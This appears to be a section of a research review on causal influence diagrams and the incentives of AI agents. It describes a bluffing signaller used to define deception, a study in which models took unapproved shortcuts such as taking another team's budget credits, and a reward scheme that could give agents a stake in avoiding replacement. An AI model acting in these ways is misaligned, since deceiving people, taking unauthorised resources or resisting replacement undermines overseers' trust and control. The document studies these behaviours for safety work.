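In 2023, Ward and colleagues proposed a causal definition of deception for games between several agents. It builds on definitions of belief and intention that refer only to behavior. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates the role of intention with a game in which a signaller is either strong or weak and can defend or retreat. A target sees the signaller's choice and decides whether to attack.

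Suppose the signaller is weak 10% of the time. It gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gains 1 by attacking a weak signaller and loses 1 by attacking a strong one. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

| Signaller's policy | Target attacks after a retreat | Target never attacks |
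|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Defend only when strong | 2.8 | 3.0 |

If the target were certain not to attack, the signaller would do better by being honest. It therefore bluffs to prevent an attack, so it intends that effect. One possible remedy is a path-specific objective that scores the signaller as if the target would never attack, which would make honesty its best policy. In a real conversation, designers would need to identify which of the listener's beliefs and reactions to treat this way.

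According to the list of papers on the Causal Incentives website, Ward and colleagues illustrated their definition with experiments on reinforcement learning agents and language models. Friedl and colleagues later proved that feedback on behavior alone can't guarantee an honest agent.

### Do incentives predict what agents do?

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents take a shortcut more often when it helps them finish a task. One of its comparisons is close to deleting a path from an influence diagram and observing what changes, although the paper doesn't use these diagrams.

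They gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to run out of budget. The agent can scale the service down and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers varied the conditions and ran each combination three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 5.1% of them. The rates below are for 210 runs per condition:

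| Condition | Shortcut allowed | Shortcut useful | Official route works | Took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Yes | Yes | 1.9% |
| Vague policy | Unclear | Yes | Yes | 6.7% |
| Permission given | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8.1% |
| Permission given, no benefit | Yes | No | Yes | 0.5% |
| Official route blocked | No | Yes | No | 17.6% |

The third and fourth rows differ only in whether the shortcut is useful. Agents almost never took the shortcut when it had no effect on the task, as we would expect if they use it as a means to finish. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference compared with the baseline.

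The size of the benefit also seems to matter. A diagram of the baseline has a path from the shortcut to success, so it admits an incentive to use the shortcut. But agents finished the task in about 99% of runs when the official route was open, so the shortcut could hardly improve their chances. Blocking the official route leaves the same path in the diagram but makes the shortcut far more valuable.

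Task success was not these agents' only goal. If it had been, every agent able to use the shortcut would have used it when nothing else worked. Some agents may have lacked the skill, but others chose to stop. When there was a shortfall of 500 credits and no official solution, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. A diagram for GPT-5.5 would need a second utility node for following policy, and the graph wouldn't show which goal would take priority.

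Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked condition with the Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models of the policy reduced this to four, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

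Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that many supposed incentives for AI agents have no effect. The paper's first proposition is that if a change leaves an agent's options and payoffs the same, the agent's best action does not change either. Su calls this trivial but useful for spotting ineffective promises, such as a bonus the agent can never spend.

The proposition as stated omits a condition. A weather forecast can change a holidaymaker's best choice without changing their options or payoffs, because it carries information. Su's own discussion recognises information as a third way to affect behavior. In an influence diagram, a message in a prompt is an observation, and an optimal agent can ignore it if it is nonrequisite. A promised bonus for success gives no information about which answer is correct, so it should make no difference. By contrast, the o3 checkpoints in the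 previous section learned which style of code their grader preferred, and that information does help in choosing what to write.

Su tested the idea on 60 tasks, such as finding a time for a meeting. Telling a model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success had no detectable effect. The model succeeded on 87% of tasks with this message and 90% without it ($p = 0.62$). This is weak evidence, because the model was already at or near 100% on three of the four kinds of task, so a prompt could have helped much only on the 15 scheduling tasks.

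In a second comparison, valuable tasks went to a stronger model, more computation was allowed, and every failed task got one retry. Success on the scheduling tasks rose from 60% to 100%, at almost five times the overall cost. Su attributes the gain to allocating resources rather than changing words. The result doesn't show that an agent worked harder in response to an incentive, since a different model handled the valuable tasks.

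Su also proposes a system in which agents earn more resources and authority the longer they serve well. He acknowledges the danger that an agent may have an incentive to avoid being replaced if future benefits depend on staying in service. The incentive follows the path action → continued service → later rewards.

### Who uses the diagrams

A few researchers outside the group that developed the theory have adopted it, including Hahm and colleagues at KAIST, a Korean university, and Benthall and Lujan at American institutions. Benthall and Lujan extend structural causal influence models to recurring decisions by agents with limited memory and computing power, and are building scikit-agent, an open-source library for such models.

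Other applications have closer ties to the founders. MONA comes from Google DeepMind, and its first author had earlier developed path-specific objectives with Carey and Everitt. Everitt is also one of Friedl's co-authors. The PyCID software seems to have a small following. In 2025, the tracking site Ecosyste.ms recorded 109 stars and 17 copies of its code on GitHub, with no updates since September 2023. These are weak measures of use, because people can use a library without starring it and can draw a diagram without any software.

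Neither MONA nor Causal Influence Prompting reports use in a deployed product. It remains unclear whether AI companies use causal influence diagrams in their internal safety reviews or published safety documents.

Causal influence diagrams can be hard to draw for deployed systems because some important variables are vague. A file permission is easy to define, but "the code does what the user wanted" or "the user's real preferences" is not. The full graph may also be unknown, especially when an agent can run arbitrary commands, since any command could create a route to the grader that the diagram omits. In that case, the absence of a path from the diagram is only as reliable as the security measures meant to block that path.

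The graph can also change while the agent works. In one of Hahm and colleagues' phone tasks, a harmless-looking request to follow a friend's suggestion became dangerous when the agent read messages about planning a theft. A diagram drawn before the task would have missed this risk. An agent that gains access to a new tool also needs a new analysis, even if its training hasn't changed.

A company needs to know which incentives are strong enough to matter. Experiments like *Instrumental Choices* can help measure their strength. A diagram of the agent's task shows which permissions, observations and routes to success to vary, and repeated runs show how much the agent's behavior changes in response.
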